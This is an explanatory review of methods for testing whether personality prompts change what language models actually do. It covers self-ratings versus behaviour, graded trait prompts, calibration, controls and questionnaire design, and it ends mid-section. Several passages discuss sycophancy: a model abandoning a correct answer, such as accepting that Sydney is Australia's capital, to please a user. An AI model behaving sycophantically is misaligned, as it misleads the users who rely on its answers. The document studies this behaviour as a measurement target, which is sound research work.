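# Measuring whether prompted personality traits change what language models do

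## The question and the ideas needed to test it

A trait prompt is a passage in a language model's instructions that tells the model to have a personality trait, such as agreeableness, caution or boldness. Developers use trait prompts to give a chatbot a consistent manner, and researchers use them to make one model stand in for many kinds of people. The easiest way to check whether a trait prompt has worked is to score the model on a personality questionnaire designed for humans. But Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that such self-reports are useful only if they reliably predict behaviour. A model can describe itself as cautious without acting cautiously, so testing a trait prompt requires measuring both what the model says about itself and what it does.

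Suppose a prompt tells a model that it is extremely agreeable. A researcher asks the model to rate the statement "I am considerate" from 1 to 5, and it answers 5. A user then asks it for the capital of Australia. The model answers Canberra, the user replies that everyone knows it is Sydney, and the model either keeps its answer or gives in. The rating is a say measure, which scores what the model says about itself. Whether the model gives in is a do measure, which scores what it does in a task with no questions about personality.

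Neither score means much alone, because the model might have rated itself 5 or given way on Sydney without the trait prompt. Models tend to give flattering profiles of themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models scored unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism by default. So the researcher needs the same two scores from the same model under a different prompt, perhaps one that asks for low agreeableness, to compare with the first pair.

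### Three relations and four outcomes

Scores from two or more prompts allow three comparisons. The prompt-to-say relation is how much self-ratings change when the prompt changes, and it shows whether the model took up the description at all. The prompt-to-do relation is how much conduct changes when the prompt changes. If conduct changes in the direction the trait predicts, the trait has transferred, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether a personality prompt works. The say-to-do relation is whether runs with higher self-ratings also end more often in giving way, regardless of the prompt.

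Researchers usually express the say-to-do relation as a correlation. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relation and +1 means a perfect match. In an example from W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, the correlation is positive if people with higher sociability scores go to more parties.

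A correlation between self-ratings and behavior across prompts is easy to mistake for evidence that self-ratings predict behavior under a given prompt. Suppose that under a low-agreeableness prompt the model rates itself 2 every time and gives way in 20 of 100 conversations, while under a high-agreeableness prompt it rates itself 5 every time and gives way in 60 of 100. Across all 200 conversations, self-rating and giving way correlate at about 0.41. Yet within either set of 100 the rating never varies, so it cannot help predict which conversations will end in "Sydney". The correlation arises because the prompt changed both the rating and the behavior, and the rating adds no information once the prompt is known.

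Leaving the say-to-do relation aside, a trait prompt can have four outcomes.

| Self-ratings | Conduct | What it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Moves | The trait carried over from description to action |
| Move | Stays put | The prompt changed how the model describes itself and little else |
| Stay put | Moves | The prompt affects conduct in a way the questionnaire misses |
| Stay put | Stays put | The prompt failed, or neither measure could register its effect |

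The second row has drawn the most attention because experiments so far have mostly found that prompts change self-reports more than behaviour. All four readings are provisional. If the model's self-rating was already 5 before the prompt, it has no room to rise. If no prompt would change the model's answer about Canberra, the conversation about capitals is a poor test of agreeableness.

### Traits, items and intentions

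Most research on personality in language models uses the Big Five, five broad traits on which people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* summarizes agreeable people as tending to be trustful, altruistic, modest and warm, conscientious people as orderly, dutiful and self-disciplined, and neurotic people as anxious, angry and self-conscious. Extraversion covers being gregarious, assertive and talkative, and openness covers imagination, curiosity and a liking for variety.

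Questionnaires measure these traits with Likert items, statements that the respondent rates on a numbered scale of agreement, such as "I am considerate" rated from 1 to 5. The BFI-2, a common Big Five questionnaire, has 60 items and averages 12 of them to score each trait. A reverse-scored item describes the opposite of the trait, so the researcher flips the answer before averaging. On a 1-to-5 scale, a 5 for "I am often rude" becomes 6 − 5 = 1 towards agreeableness. This reduces the effect of agreeing with every statement. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that always answers 5 averages 3 instead of 5.

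Broad traits include narrower ones that can conflict. One well-validated inventory divides agreeableness into trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness, according to *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*. In the Canberra case, a compliant model would agree that the capital is Sydney, while a straightforward one would kindly repeat that it is Canberra. Both could rate themselves 5 on "I am considerate" and both would be acting in character, so a researcher has to decide beforehand which response counts as agreeable. Han and colleagues tested agreeableness by measuring sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion at the expense of objectivity, on moral dilemmas that have no objectively correct answer. The model answers once, then sees the same dilemma with a contrary opinion from the user, and the score records whether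 it changes its answer. This removes the conflict between pleasing the user and stating a fact, but a model that changes its moral judgment to please someone is still not being very straightforward.

The Theory of Planned Behavior (TPB) starts with one specific act. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, describe three things that shape a person's intention to do something: their attitude (how good or bad they think doing it would be), the subjective norm (the social pressure they feel about doing it) and perceived behavioural control (how easy or hard they expect it to be). Intention predicts the act, and perceived control improves the prediction a little. Someone who thinks a run tomorrow morning would do them good, whose friends all run and who is free at seven will probably intend to go, and has a fair chance of going.

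TPB items therefore specify a target, an action, a context and a time. Kocielnik and colleagues, who adapted the theory to language models, compare a Big Five item, "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with a TPB item for a gambling task, "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". An intention item for the Canberra case might read "If a user disputes a correct answer in this conversation, I intend to keep it".

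Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, argues that a predictor does better "almost by definition" as it gets closer to being as specific as the act, but that it also explains less. If someone is dominant in business meetings, it adds nothing to say that they have a tendency to be dominant in business meetings. Similarly, if a model states an intention to keep correct answers and then keeps them, this shows that it is consistent, but not whether it is agreeable. The broad item tests a more interesting claim, although it is a weaker predictor.

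### How well people's answers predict their acts

The best-known estimate for humans comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968). In a passage Funder quotes, Mischel wrote that personality scores from questionnaires persistently correlate "between .20 and .30" with almost anything measured by other means. Kocielnik and colleagues cite the same book for the claim that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. A later review raised the upper limit to 0.40. All of these figures are well below 1, which matters more than the exact limit.

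Newer results are similar, even when the method favours the traits. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes work by Elleman and colleagues, who searched 200 everyday behaviours for the ten most closely tied to each Big Five trait. The average correlation between a trait and its ten behaviours ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) to 0.36 for extraversion. Correlations can be weaker for laboratory tasks. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, a new task built to measure self-control correlated at 0.19 with a self-control questionnaire, and the conventional tasks tested alongside it showed no significant relation to the questionnaire.

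Intentions predict actions better than traits do. Armitage and Conner pooled 48 tests and found an average correlation of 0.47 between the intention to do a specific thing and later doing it. A later meta-analysis confined to food, *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, found 0.45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with the other. An intention therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in the act, compared with 4% for a trait that correlates at 0.20.

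Even 0.47 is probably too high a benchmark for language models. Many of the human studies measured behaviour by asking people afterwards what they had done, whereas a do measure for a language model always uses observed behaviour. Where Armitage and Conner could separate the two kinds of evidence, intention and perceived control together accounted for 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour and 20% of the variation in behaviour that was observed or taken from records.

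The correlations are low partly because any act has many causes. If ten independent causes contributed equally to whether someone gives way in an argument, each would correlate with giving way at 1/√10, or about 0.32, even with perfect measurement. Funder argues that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are near the most one could expect when behaviour has several determinants, and that they are enough to get a yes-or-no prediction right 65–70% of the time. Another reason is that a questionnaire measures how someone usually behaves, while a task records what they do once, often when they are trying their hardest. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* repeats this explanation from research on self-control. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that traits predict a person's momentary behaviour weakly but their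 typical behaviour very well. Two hundred arguments about different facts come closer to measuring typical behaviour than one argument about Canberra does.

All of these correlations describe people as researchers found them, whereas a trait prompt is an intervention. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* warns that how well a variable predicts behaviour does not show how much behaviour will change when someone manipulates that variable. A standardised effect size, *d*, is a useful measure of that change. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores around their average. If a prompt raises self-rated agreeableness from 3 to 4 and scores typically spread by 0.5, then *d* = 2. Because *d* has no units, it can put questionnaire points and numbers of cards flipped on one scale. It needs careful interpretation with language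 models because they may give nearly the same answer on every run, which makes the spread tiny and *d* enormous even for a small change.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that succeeded in strengthening their intentions. On average, intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour changed by *d* = 0.36, a little over half as much. This is a closer human comparison for a prompted model than any of the correlations, because in both cases an experimenter changes what the subject reports about itself and then measures its behaviour. However, these experiments concerned intentions to perform particular acts, and a change in a broad trait should be expected to carry over to behaviour less.

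It is therefore unreasonable to expect a model's behavior to match its self-description perfectly. People's behavior doesn't perfectly match their traits or intentions, and a model that only loosely follows its self-description may be doing no worse than they do. The human figures are also unsuitable as a pass mark, because a correlation depends on how widely the trait scores are spread. If a trait correlates at 0.20 with some act, doubling the spread of trait scores while everything else stays the same raises the correlation to about 0.38. A researcher who prompts only for extremely low and extremely high agreeableness spreads the trait much more widely than it varies among ordinary people, and can get a high correlation from a modest underlying effect.

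### Default traits and prompted traits

A model's default traits are those a questionnaire measures under ordinary instructions, when no prompt has assigned it a personality. They come from training. Han and colleagues studied these before prompted traits. They gave personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 12 models trained to follow instructions, under three general-purpose prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is), with three repeats of each. About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that human research predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

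That result concerns default traits, so it does not settle what happens when a prompt sets the trait. Default scores differ between models for many reasons in their training, and within one model they may hardly differ, which leaves little variation to compare with behaviour. A trait prompt can produce much larger differences, and the researcher decides which run gets which level. If the model gives in more often under the high-agreeableness prompt, and there are enough runs to rule out chance, then something in the prompt caused the difference.

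The trait may not be what led the model to accept Sydney as the answer. A prompt that tells a model to be agreeable may also explicitly tell it to agree with people, and a model that then accepts Sydney has followed an instruction. How much a paired test can show about a trait therefore depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt.

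## Writing prompts that set a trait at several levels

The simplest way to vary a trait is to write one prompt for a low level and one for a high level. In the Canberra example, the model gave way in 20 of 100 conversations under the low prompt and in 60 under the high one. Two prompts can't show how the behavior changes between those levels. With five levels, the counts might be 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, a steady increase. They could also be 20, 20, 20, 60 and 60, which would suggest that something in the fourth prompt switches the model to a different way of behaving. Or they could be 20, 55, 60, 60 and 60, in which case nearly all of the increase comes from the first step and stronger wording after that adds almost nothing.

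A graded battery gives the same questionnaire and tasks at every level, so it shows whether the effect is monotone (never reversing as the level rises), where it saturates, and whether the middle levels differ from each other. This is especially useful for comparing what a model says about itself with what it does. If self-rated agreeableness rises evenly from 1 to 5 but the model's rate of giving way jumps only once, between the third and fourth levels, the model's self-description doesn't match its behavior across most of the range. Comparing only the highest and lowest levels would miss this, because both measures are higher at the top level than at the bottom.

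If the effect is linear, two extreme levels are the most efficient way to measure its slope, and five evenly spaced levels need about twice as many runs for the same precision. A researcher could reasonably use two levels to test whether a prompt has any effect, but would need intermediate levels to test whether wording such as "moderately agreeable" affects a model's behavior.

Trait levels are difficult to write because we can order them by their wording but don't know how far apart they are. For example, "very agreeable" is clearly stronger than "agreeable", but nobody knows in advance how much stronger it is for a given model.

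### Grading with adjectives

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts for nine levels of each Big Five trait. They started from a list of 70 adjectives, grouped in opposites, that earlier research had linked to the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. A psychometrician added adjectives for the parts of their questionnaire that the list did not cover, bringing the total to 104. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*.

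Qualifiers in front of the adjectives set the levels. A level 7 extraversion prompt uses the high adjectives without a qualifier: "extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". Level 4, just below the midpoint, uses weakened low adjectives, such as "a bit introverted" and "a bit silent". Levels 1 and 9 put "extremely" in front of the low and high adjectives, respectively. Each prompt also includes one of 50 short biographies, with details such as a liking for remodelling homes. Five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies make 2,250 prompts, and each model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire under each prompt.

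Serapio-García and colleagues measured how well the scores followed the levels using Spearman's rank correlation (*ρ*). It correlates ranks instead of raw values, so it does not assume that the levels are evenly spaced. Eleven of the 12 models had an average *ρ* of at least 0.80 across the five traits, so in most models a higher prompted level reliably produced a higher questionnaire score.

The rank correlation (*ρ*) between prompted levels and scores can be high even when the scores move little. On extraversion, *ρ* was 0.96 for Flan-PaLM 8B and 0.97 for the much larger Flan-PaLM 540B. But the smaller model's median score rose from 1.67 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest, while the larger model's rose from 1.07 to 4.98, almost the whole scale. The scores of the weakest model, Mistral 7B Instruct, moved by only 0.78 points on average across the traits, although its *ρ* for extraversion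 was still 0.80. Researchers should therefore report the score at every level alongside the correlation.

The range of scores can also be lopsided. Under openness prompts, GPT-4o mini's median went from 1.10 to 3.38, with a *ρ* of 0.97. The lowest score was almost at the bottom of the scale, but the highest was only slightly above the middle. If such a model then showed no increase in open-minded behaviour at the upper levels, the prompt would be a more likely cause than the task.

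Serapio-García and colleagues also tried setting all five traits at once, each to extremely low or extremely high. The range of scores shrank even for the largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, whose scores moved by 3.67 points on average when the prompt set one trait and by 2.53 when it set all five. Prompting one trait at a time gives a graded battery a wider range and makes it easier to tell which trait caused a change.

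The same prompts also affected what models wrote. The largest model from each of four families wrote social media posts under all 2,250 prompts, and a program that estimates a writer's personality from text scored the posts. The average rank correlation between the prompted level and the estimated trait was between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. Writing posts is closer to conduct than answering a questionnaire is, but some of the correlation may come from models repeating words from their prompts. The prompts' adjectives for high neuroticism include "depressed" and "nervous", and both were among the most frequent words in the posts that Flan-PaLM 540B wrote at the highest neuroticism level.

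Another way to grade a trait is to write different adjectives for each level. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) does this for 16 narrower traits, with five levels each. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring" and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". Separate adjectives allow more natural descriptions than qualifiers like "a bit", but they make it harder to keep the levels on one scale. The lowest level here is mild warmth, whereas the lowest level in the nine-level scheme would be extreme coldness.

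Chittem and colleagues tested levels 1, 3 and 5 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with each model's unprompted scores, most trait scores fell sharply at level 1, stayed close at level 3 and rose sharply at level 5. The prompt makes this gradient easy to produce because it states the number of the requested level, lists the adjectives for all five levels, and then asks for answers on a scale from 1 to 5. A model told to operate at 5 can answer 5 without using the adjectives. The test also included no behavioural task, so the gradient may exist only in the answers. A trait prompt for a graded battery should describe the level in words and leave out the number.

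### A ladder of risk preferences

Both sets of adjectives describe broad traits. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, varied a more specific one, appetite for risk, and checked their prompts against behaviour instead of a questionnaire. They mainly wanted to know how two agents with different attitudes to risk compromise when they choose together, so they first had to make agents that differed reliably when choosing alone.

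Each agent is a run of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It plays 120 rounds of a foraging game, and in each round it chooses one of nine locations in a line. The agent earns the square of the location's number in points, from 1 at location 1 to 81 at location 9. A predator waits at the far end, and the agent loses 10 points if it is attacked. Attacks are more likely at higher locations, but the agent has to learn the probabilities from experience. There are two predators, one more dangerous than the other.

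The average location is already a usable do measure. Okada and colleagues also fitted a model of choice to each agent's decisions, to separate its taste for risk from how it learns. In that model, the value of a location is

*V* · *r*^θ − (1 − *V*) · 10^θ

where *V* is the agent's current estimate of the chance of escaping attack there, *r* is the reward, and θ is its risk preference. A θ of 1 means that the agent simply goes by the average payoff. Below 1, large rewards count for less and the agent becomes cautious, while above 1 they count for more and it becomes bold.

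Suppose an agent thinks it has a 95% chance of escaping at location 2, which pays 4 points, and a 50% chance at location 8, which pays 64. With θ = 1, the values are 3.3 and 27, so it should go to location 8. With θ = 0.33, they are about 1.39 and 0.90, so it should prefer location 2. With θ = 0, only the chance of escape matters.

Okada and colleagues wrote a five-step ladder of prompts from cautious to bold (L1 to L5) and three further candidates (N1 to N3), then ran 50 agents with each prompt. The prompts follow the Theory of Planned Behavior. Each combines an attitude to risk with an intention for how to act when a choice involves risk, and none mentions foraging, predators or locations. The table lists the prompts in order of fitted risk preference.

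| String | What it tells the agent, in brief | Fitted θ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Avoiding risk is wise; intend to take the safe, sure option | 0.00 | Dropped |
| L2 | Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean toward the safer option | 0.00 | Dropped |
| N1 | The highest average payoff is best; intend to weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 | Kept as "averse" |
| N2 | A fair risk is worth taking; intend to be bold only when it pays on balance | 0.57 | Dropped |
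| L3 | Weigh risk and safety about equally; no strong intention | 0.70 | Kept as "neutral" |
| L4 | Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean toward the bolder option | 1.40 | Kept as "risky" |
| N3 | Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; intend to lean toward the bolder option | 1.43 | Dropped |
| L5 | Risks are worth taking for a larger reward; intend to take the bold option | 1.46 | Dropped |

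The rank correlation between an agent's prompted level, from L1 to L5, and its fitted θ was 0.94, but the levels were unevenly spaced. θ did not change from L1 to L2, rose by about 0.70 from L2 to L3 and again from L3 to L4, and rose by only 0.07 from L4 to L5. The five levels of wording therefore produced roughly three levels of behaviour, which neither the correlation nor a comparison of L1 with L5 would have shown.

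Every agent given L1 or L2 stayed at location 1 in every round. Okada and colleagues therefore describe the two strings as behaviourally inert, which is a little misleading, because both changed the model's behaviour a great deal. Without any persona, the same model chose an average location of 4.26 over the last 60 rounds. But location 1 is the bottom of the scale, so the results have no variation that could separate a strongly cautious prompt from a mildly cautious one.

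The string kept as "averse" tells agents to seek the highest average payoff and doesn't mention disliking risk. An agent that followed it literally would have a θ close to 1. In practice, agents given this string were more cautious than those given the neutral string or no persona, so the name "averse" fits their behavior but not the wording of the prompt. In the main experiment, they earned an average of 7.70 points per round, compared with 11.62 for agents without a persona and 14.68 for the risky ones.

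The three strings that Okada and colleagues kept produced clearly separate groups. Over the last 60 solo rounds of the main experiment, the averse agents chose an average location of 3.11, the neutral agents 4.45 and the risky agents 7.18. The step from neutral to risky is about twice as large as the step from averse to neutral.

### Intentions, labels and broad traits compared

In a smaller pilot with ten agents per level, Okada and colleagues compared three ways of writing prompts for five levels, using the same task. The rank correlation between level and fitted risk preference was 0.92 for their attitude-and-intention strings, 0.93 for direct labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", and 0.88 for statements in the style of the Big Five.

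The ladders differed more in their range of average θ, which ran from 0.00 to about 1.35 on the first two but only from 0.07 to 0.92 on the Big Five ladder. Even the boldest Big Five prompt produced agents that were slightly averse to risk. This fits research on humans, in which broad traits only weakly predict specific acts. A researcher testing a broad trait should therefore expect a smaller effect from the same number of levels and plan for more runs.

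Okada and colleagues chose the intention strings because they gave a wide and targeted range of risk preferences. In the pilot, though, a plain label telling the model how risk-tolerant it is did just as well as spelling out an attitude and an intention. With ten agents per level, the pilot could easily have missed a small difference.

Their other objection to the Big Five prompts is that these prompts also changed how agents learned. The fitted model has one parameter for how strongly an outcome changes the agent's estimate of the danger (the learning rate) and another for how far that change spreads to neighbouring locations. Both varied across the levels of all three ladders, so they are a weak reason to prefer one ladder over another. The average learning rate ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 for the Big Five statements, from 0.10 to 0.73 for the intention strings and from 0.20 to 0.95 for the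 direct labels.

Some of this variation probably does not reflect differences in learning. An agent that always stays at location 1 provides almost no evidence of how it would respond to danger elsewhere, so its fitted learning rate is hard to interpret. The validation study has the same problem. Its estimated learning rates were 0.00 for L1 and L2, 0.89 for L3 and 0.12 for L5, but these estimates do not show that cautious agents cannot learn.

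### Calibrating the levels

With all of these methods, researchers write the levels first and find out how strong they are afterwards. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the strength first. They use activation steering, which changes a model's internal computations while it writes, instead of changing its prompt. They train an add-on that pushes those computations towards a described trait, with one setting that controls how strongly it pushes.

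That setting has no meaning in itself, so they calibrate it. For each trait, they try 13 settings, from zero upwards, on ten questions. A language model judge scores how strongly each response expresses the trait, from 0 to 100. They then fit a curve to the average scores that never falls as the setting rises, and use it to find the setting that should produce a given average, such as 60. Finally, they test that setting on ten new questions.

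For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on the new questions. Across seven traits and three models, the average miss was between 4.7 and 6.2 points. Those figures cover only the requests that the calibration curve could reach, which were 22, 20 and 14 out of 28 for the three models. Some misses were much larger, such as a request for 20 on hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B that produced 38.3.

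Some target levels are unreachable because the settings only push towards a trait, so they cannot bring a model below its default level. For optimism, only one target was reachable on each model. A prompt can also ask for pessimism, but the default level still determines how far the trait can move in each direction.

The right setting also depends on the system. Reaching a sycophancy score of 40 took a setting of 0.38 on the Llama model and 1.11 on Qwen. After Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen add-on further, the setting for a score of 60 dropped from 1.49 to 0.87. Prompts very likely have the same problem. The nine-level adjective prompts moved one model's score by less than a point and another's by nearly four, so a researcher who has checked a set of prompts on one model needs to check them again on the next.

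This calibration doesn't require access to a model's internals. A researcher could write 15 descriptions of agreeableness, score the model's responses under each, choose five whose scores are roughly evenly spaced, and confirm the spacing on new questions. The spacing will be less exact than it would be with a setting that can be adjusted continuously, because prompts differ by discrete changes in wording. Interpolating between two extreme prompts is another way to get intermediate levels.

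If a researcher selects prompt wordings for their effect on behaviour in a task, that effect no longer counts as a finding. Okada and colleagues could safely select their strings this way because they wanted agents with different risk preferences in order to study something else. A researcher testing whether a trait prompt affects conduct should calibrate the wordings on self-ratings or a separate task, not on the main task.

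### Controls

The first control is the same model with no trait prompt. Researchers need it to tell how much each level changes the model's behavior. In the foraging game, the average location was 4.26 with no persona. The averse string lowered it by 1.15, the neutral string raised it by 0.19, and the risky string raised it by 2.92, so the risky string accounted for most of the difference between averse and risky.

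A baseline can also reveal that a prompt moves a trait in the wrong direction. Before testing their graded adjectives, Chittem and colleagues tried an existing method that describes a person who is high in a trait. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower than its unprompted baseline on 11 of the 16 traits this method was supposed to raise, and its warmth fell from 4.90 to 2.30. A drop that large is a reason to check the scoring for mistakes.

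The second control is a neutral persona of about the same length as the others. Any persona makes the prompt longer and may encourage the model to act out a character instead of answering as an assistant. A neutral persona keeps those changes without altering the trait. The neutral string in the foraging study is only a partial control, because it has 13 words, compared with 34 in the averse string and 23 in the risky one, and still draws the agent's attention to risk. Biographical filler, like the remodelling of homes in the nine-level prompts, is better for adding a persona unrelated to the trait. Using both kinds of neutral persona would separate the effect of having a persona from the effect of mentioning risk.

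Each level also needs several wordings, because with only one, a difference between levels might come from the phrasing rather than the level of the trait. The foraging study used 50 agents per string, which measures that string's effect precisely but cannot show that another string with the same meaning would have the same effect. The strings N1, N2 and L3 all describe a balance between risk and reward, but their fitted risk preferences were 0.33, 0.57 and 0.70. The gap between N1 and L3 is half as large as the gap between the neutral and risky strings.

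The 50 biographies in the nine-level prompts show that the result does not depend on one particular background. But the adjectives at each level are the same in every biography, so a researcher who wants to generalise about a level also has to vary the description of the trait. Three to five paraphrases per level would be a reasonable start. The analysis should treat each paraphrase as a separate case, because repeated runs of one paraphrase only provide evidence about that wording.

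Finally, the trait prompt should not mention the task. An agreeableness prompt for the Canberra conversation should not mention disputed facts or users who push back. A prompt can follow this rule literally and still miss its purpose. The foraging strings never mention the game, but the risky one instructs agents to "lean toward the bolder option" when a choice involves risk, and every round of the game involves such a choice.

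### How faulty levels show up in the data

A level is inert if prompting for it changes neither the model's self-ratings nor its behaviour, compared with using no trait prompt. The wording was most likely too weak, and the researcher should rewrite it before concluding anything about behaviour. If the self-ratings change but the behaviour doesn't, the level is not inert, and the result is evidence about whether changes in self-ratings carry over to behaviour.

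A ceiling or a floor also makes neighbouring levels look alike, but it puts them at an end of the scale instead of near the baseline, and the spread between runs shrinks. L1 and L2 are the clearest case, since all 100 agents behaved identically. Fitted quantities can hit limits too. Okada and colleagues capped θ at 1.5, and 29% of their persona agents in the main experiment ended up exactly there, compared with 5% of human players. The small gap between L4 and L5 may therefore partly reflect the cap. Checking which locations the agents chose would help to settle that. Milder wording fixes a ceiling caused by the prompt, but fixing one caused by the task requires a task that allows a wider range of behaviour.

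Researchers can see off-target effects by plotting every measure, not just the intended one, against the prompted level. Serapio-García and colleagues did this for all five traits. In one model they show in detail, the openness score stayed near 3 when prompts targeted other traits, while conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted the most. Chittem and colleagues found that raising warmth lowered distrust and reserve, and took such patterns as a sign that models have learned the structure of human personality. That may be right, but they also told the model in the prompt that adjusting one trait "may affect other traits differently", which is close to asking it to change them.

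Prompting a trait can have side effects beyond personality. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) studies how shaping traits affects models' capabilities and safety. The adjective list for low openness includes "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", so a model might do badly on a reasoning task at that level because it is following the prompt. Extreme levels can also make responses harder to follow. Jin and colleagues had the judge score coherence separately for this reason, and on the Llama model only one of their three main traits stayed above their minimum coherence score on new questions. A short test of ordinary competence at every level would catch both problems.

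Prompt wording that names the behavior being measured is the hardest fault to spot, because it produces the result the researcher hoped for. One sign is an effect that jumps at the level where the phrase first appears. Another is a strong effect on the task the phrase describes, with little effect on other tasks that the same trait should influence. Serapio-García and colleagues noticed that posts written at extremely low openness expressed conservative political views, and suggested that bias in the training data might be responsible. But their adjectives for low openness include "socially conservative", and if that phrase was in the prompt, the model was following an explicit instruction.

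The direct test is to remove the suspect phrase and run the level again. In the foraging study, some agents would get only the attitude (risk-taking is worthwhile) and others only the intention (lean toward the bolder option). If the attitude alone moved agents up the line of locations, the prompt would be more than an instruction. If only the intention moved them, they would be following a stated plan, which would leave open whether that counts as having a trait.

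## Choosing and giving the questionnaire

A questionnaire has two uses in a graded battery. The first is as a manipulation check, which tests whether the prompt changed how the model describes itself. If self-rated agreeableness rises from 1.5 to 4.8 across five levels, the model has adopted the prompted description in its self-ratings. The second is to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will accept the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

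A questionnaire can work very well as a manipulation check and still be useless for predicting behavior. An ideal manipulation check gives nearly the same score on every run at a given trait level, but as in the Canberra example, a rating that never varies cannot predict which runs will end in "Sydney". A model may also pass the check for a much simpler reason than a change in personality.

### When the questionnaire repeats the prompt

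Suppose the prompt tells a model "You are considerate" and the questionnaire asks it to rate "I am considerate". An answer of 5 confirms that the prompt reached the model and shows that the model can match a word in the question to the same word in its instructions. But the model could give the same answer without treating anyone more considerately, so using the score as evidence that the model is considerate is circular.

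This kind of overlap is easy to produce by accident. The level 7 extraversion prompt in the nine-level scheme describes the model as "talkative" and "assertive". The BFI-44, an older 44-item Big Five questionnaire that *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reproduces in part, includes the items "is talkative" and "has an assertive personality". Anyone who used both would be asking the model to repeat its prompt.

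Some researchers have treated such scores as evidence of how models behave. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) tested whether role-playing prompts change models' behavior by checking whether the prompts raised the models' Big Five scores. One type of prompt raised almost all the scores for most models, and the paper concludes that prompts are effective "in altering the behavioral patterns of LLMs". The scores alone show only that the prompts changed questionnaire answers.

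The obvious remedy is to use items that share no vocabulary with the prompt. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) reworded all 84 items of two questionnaires, the BFI-44 and a 40-item survey of personal values, to make it less obvious what each item measures. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variation in models' item scores on the original BFI-44 but 24% on the reworded version, so much of the apparent consistency seems to have depended on recognisable trait words. The drop on the values survey, from 53% to 43%, was less certain.

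Rewording the items with new vocabulary rules out word matching, but a model may still be working out the answers of a character it has no tendency to act like. The models could still often identify which trait a reworded item measured, and a model that has learned the meaning of "considerate" can infer how a considerate person would answer almost any question.

A second remedy is to ask about parts of the trait that the prompt leaves out. If a prompt mentions only kindness and consideration, items on trust and modesty test whether the model extends the description to the rest of agreeableness. Researchers can also score the items that overlap with the prompt separately from the rest. If "I am considerate" rises by 3 points and everything else rises by 0.2, the model has mostly repeated its instructions.

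### Broad and narrow questionnaires

Questionnaires differ in how much conduct each item covers, and the right breadth depends on the job.

| Questionnaire | What an item looks like | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five inventory | "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others" | Checking a prompt for a broad trait |
| Self-Regulation Questionnaire | A statement about setting goals, tracking progress or changing course | Checking a prompt about self-control |
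| TPB items | "If a user disputes a correct answer in this conversation, I intend to keep it" | Predicting one act |
| Items written for models | "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" | Describing the habits of a chat model |

Big Five inventories are the natural check on a Big Five prompt, and they range from 10 to 300 items. Their weakness is that many items assume the respondent lives a human life. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives the example "I like to go to parties". The Self-Regulation Questionnaire is narrower and covers only how people direct their own behaviour towards goals, but its items are still general statements that do not name a particular task.

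TPB items are better for prediction. Kocielnik and colleagues found that they predicted behaviour in the same conversation much better than Big Five items did. But a TPB item has to describe the act, so it reveals the topic of the task to the model. A researcher who wants both a check and a predictor can give a Big Five inventory and a few TPB items, and report the results separately.

### A questionnaire about what models do

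Questionnaires written for people might fail to predict a model's behaviour because they ask about the wrong things. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing a questionnaire about habits that chat models actually have.

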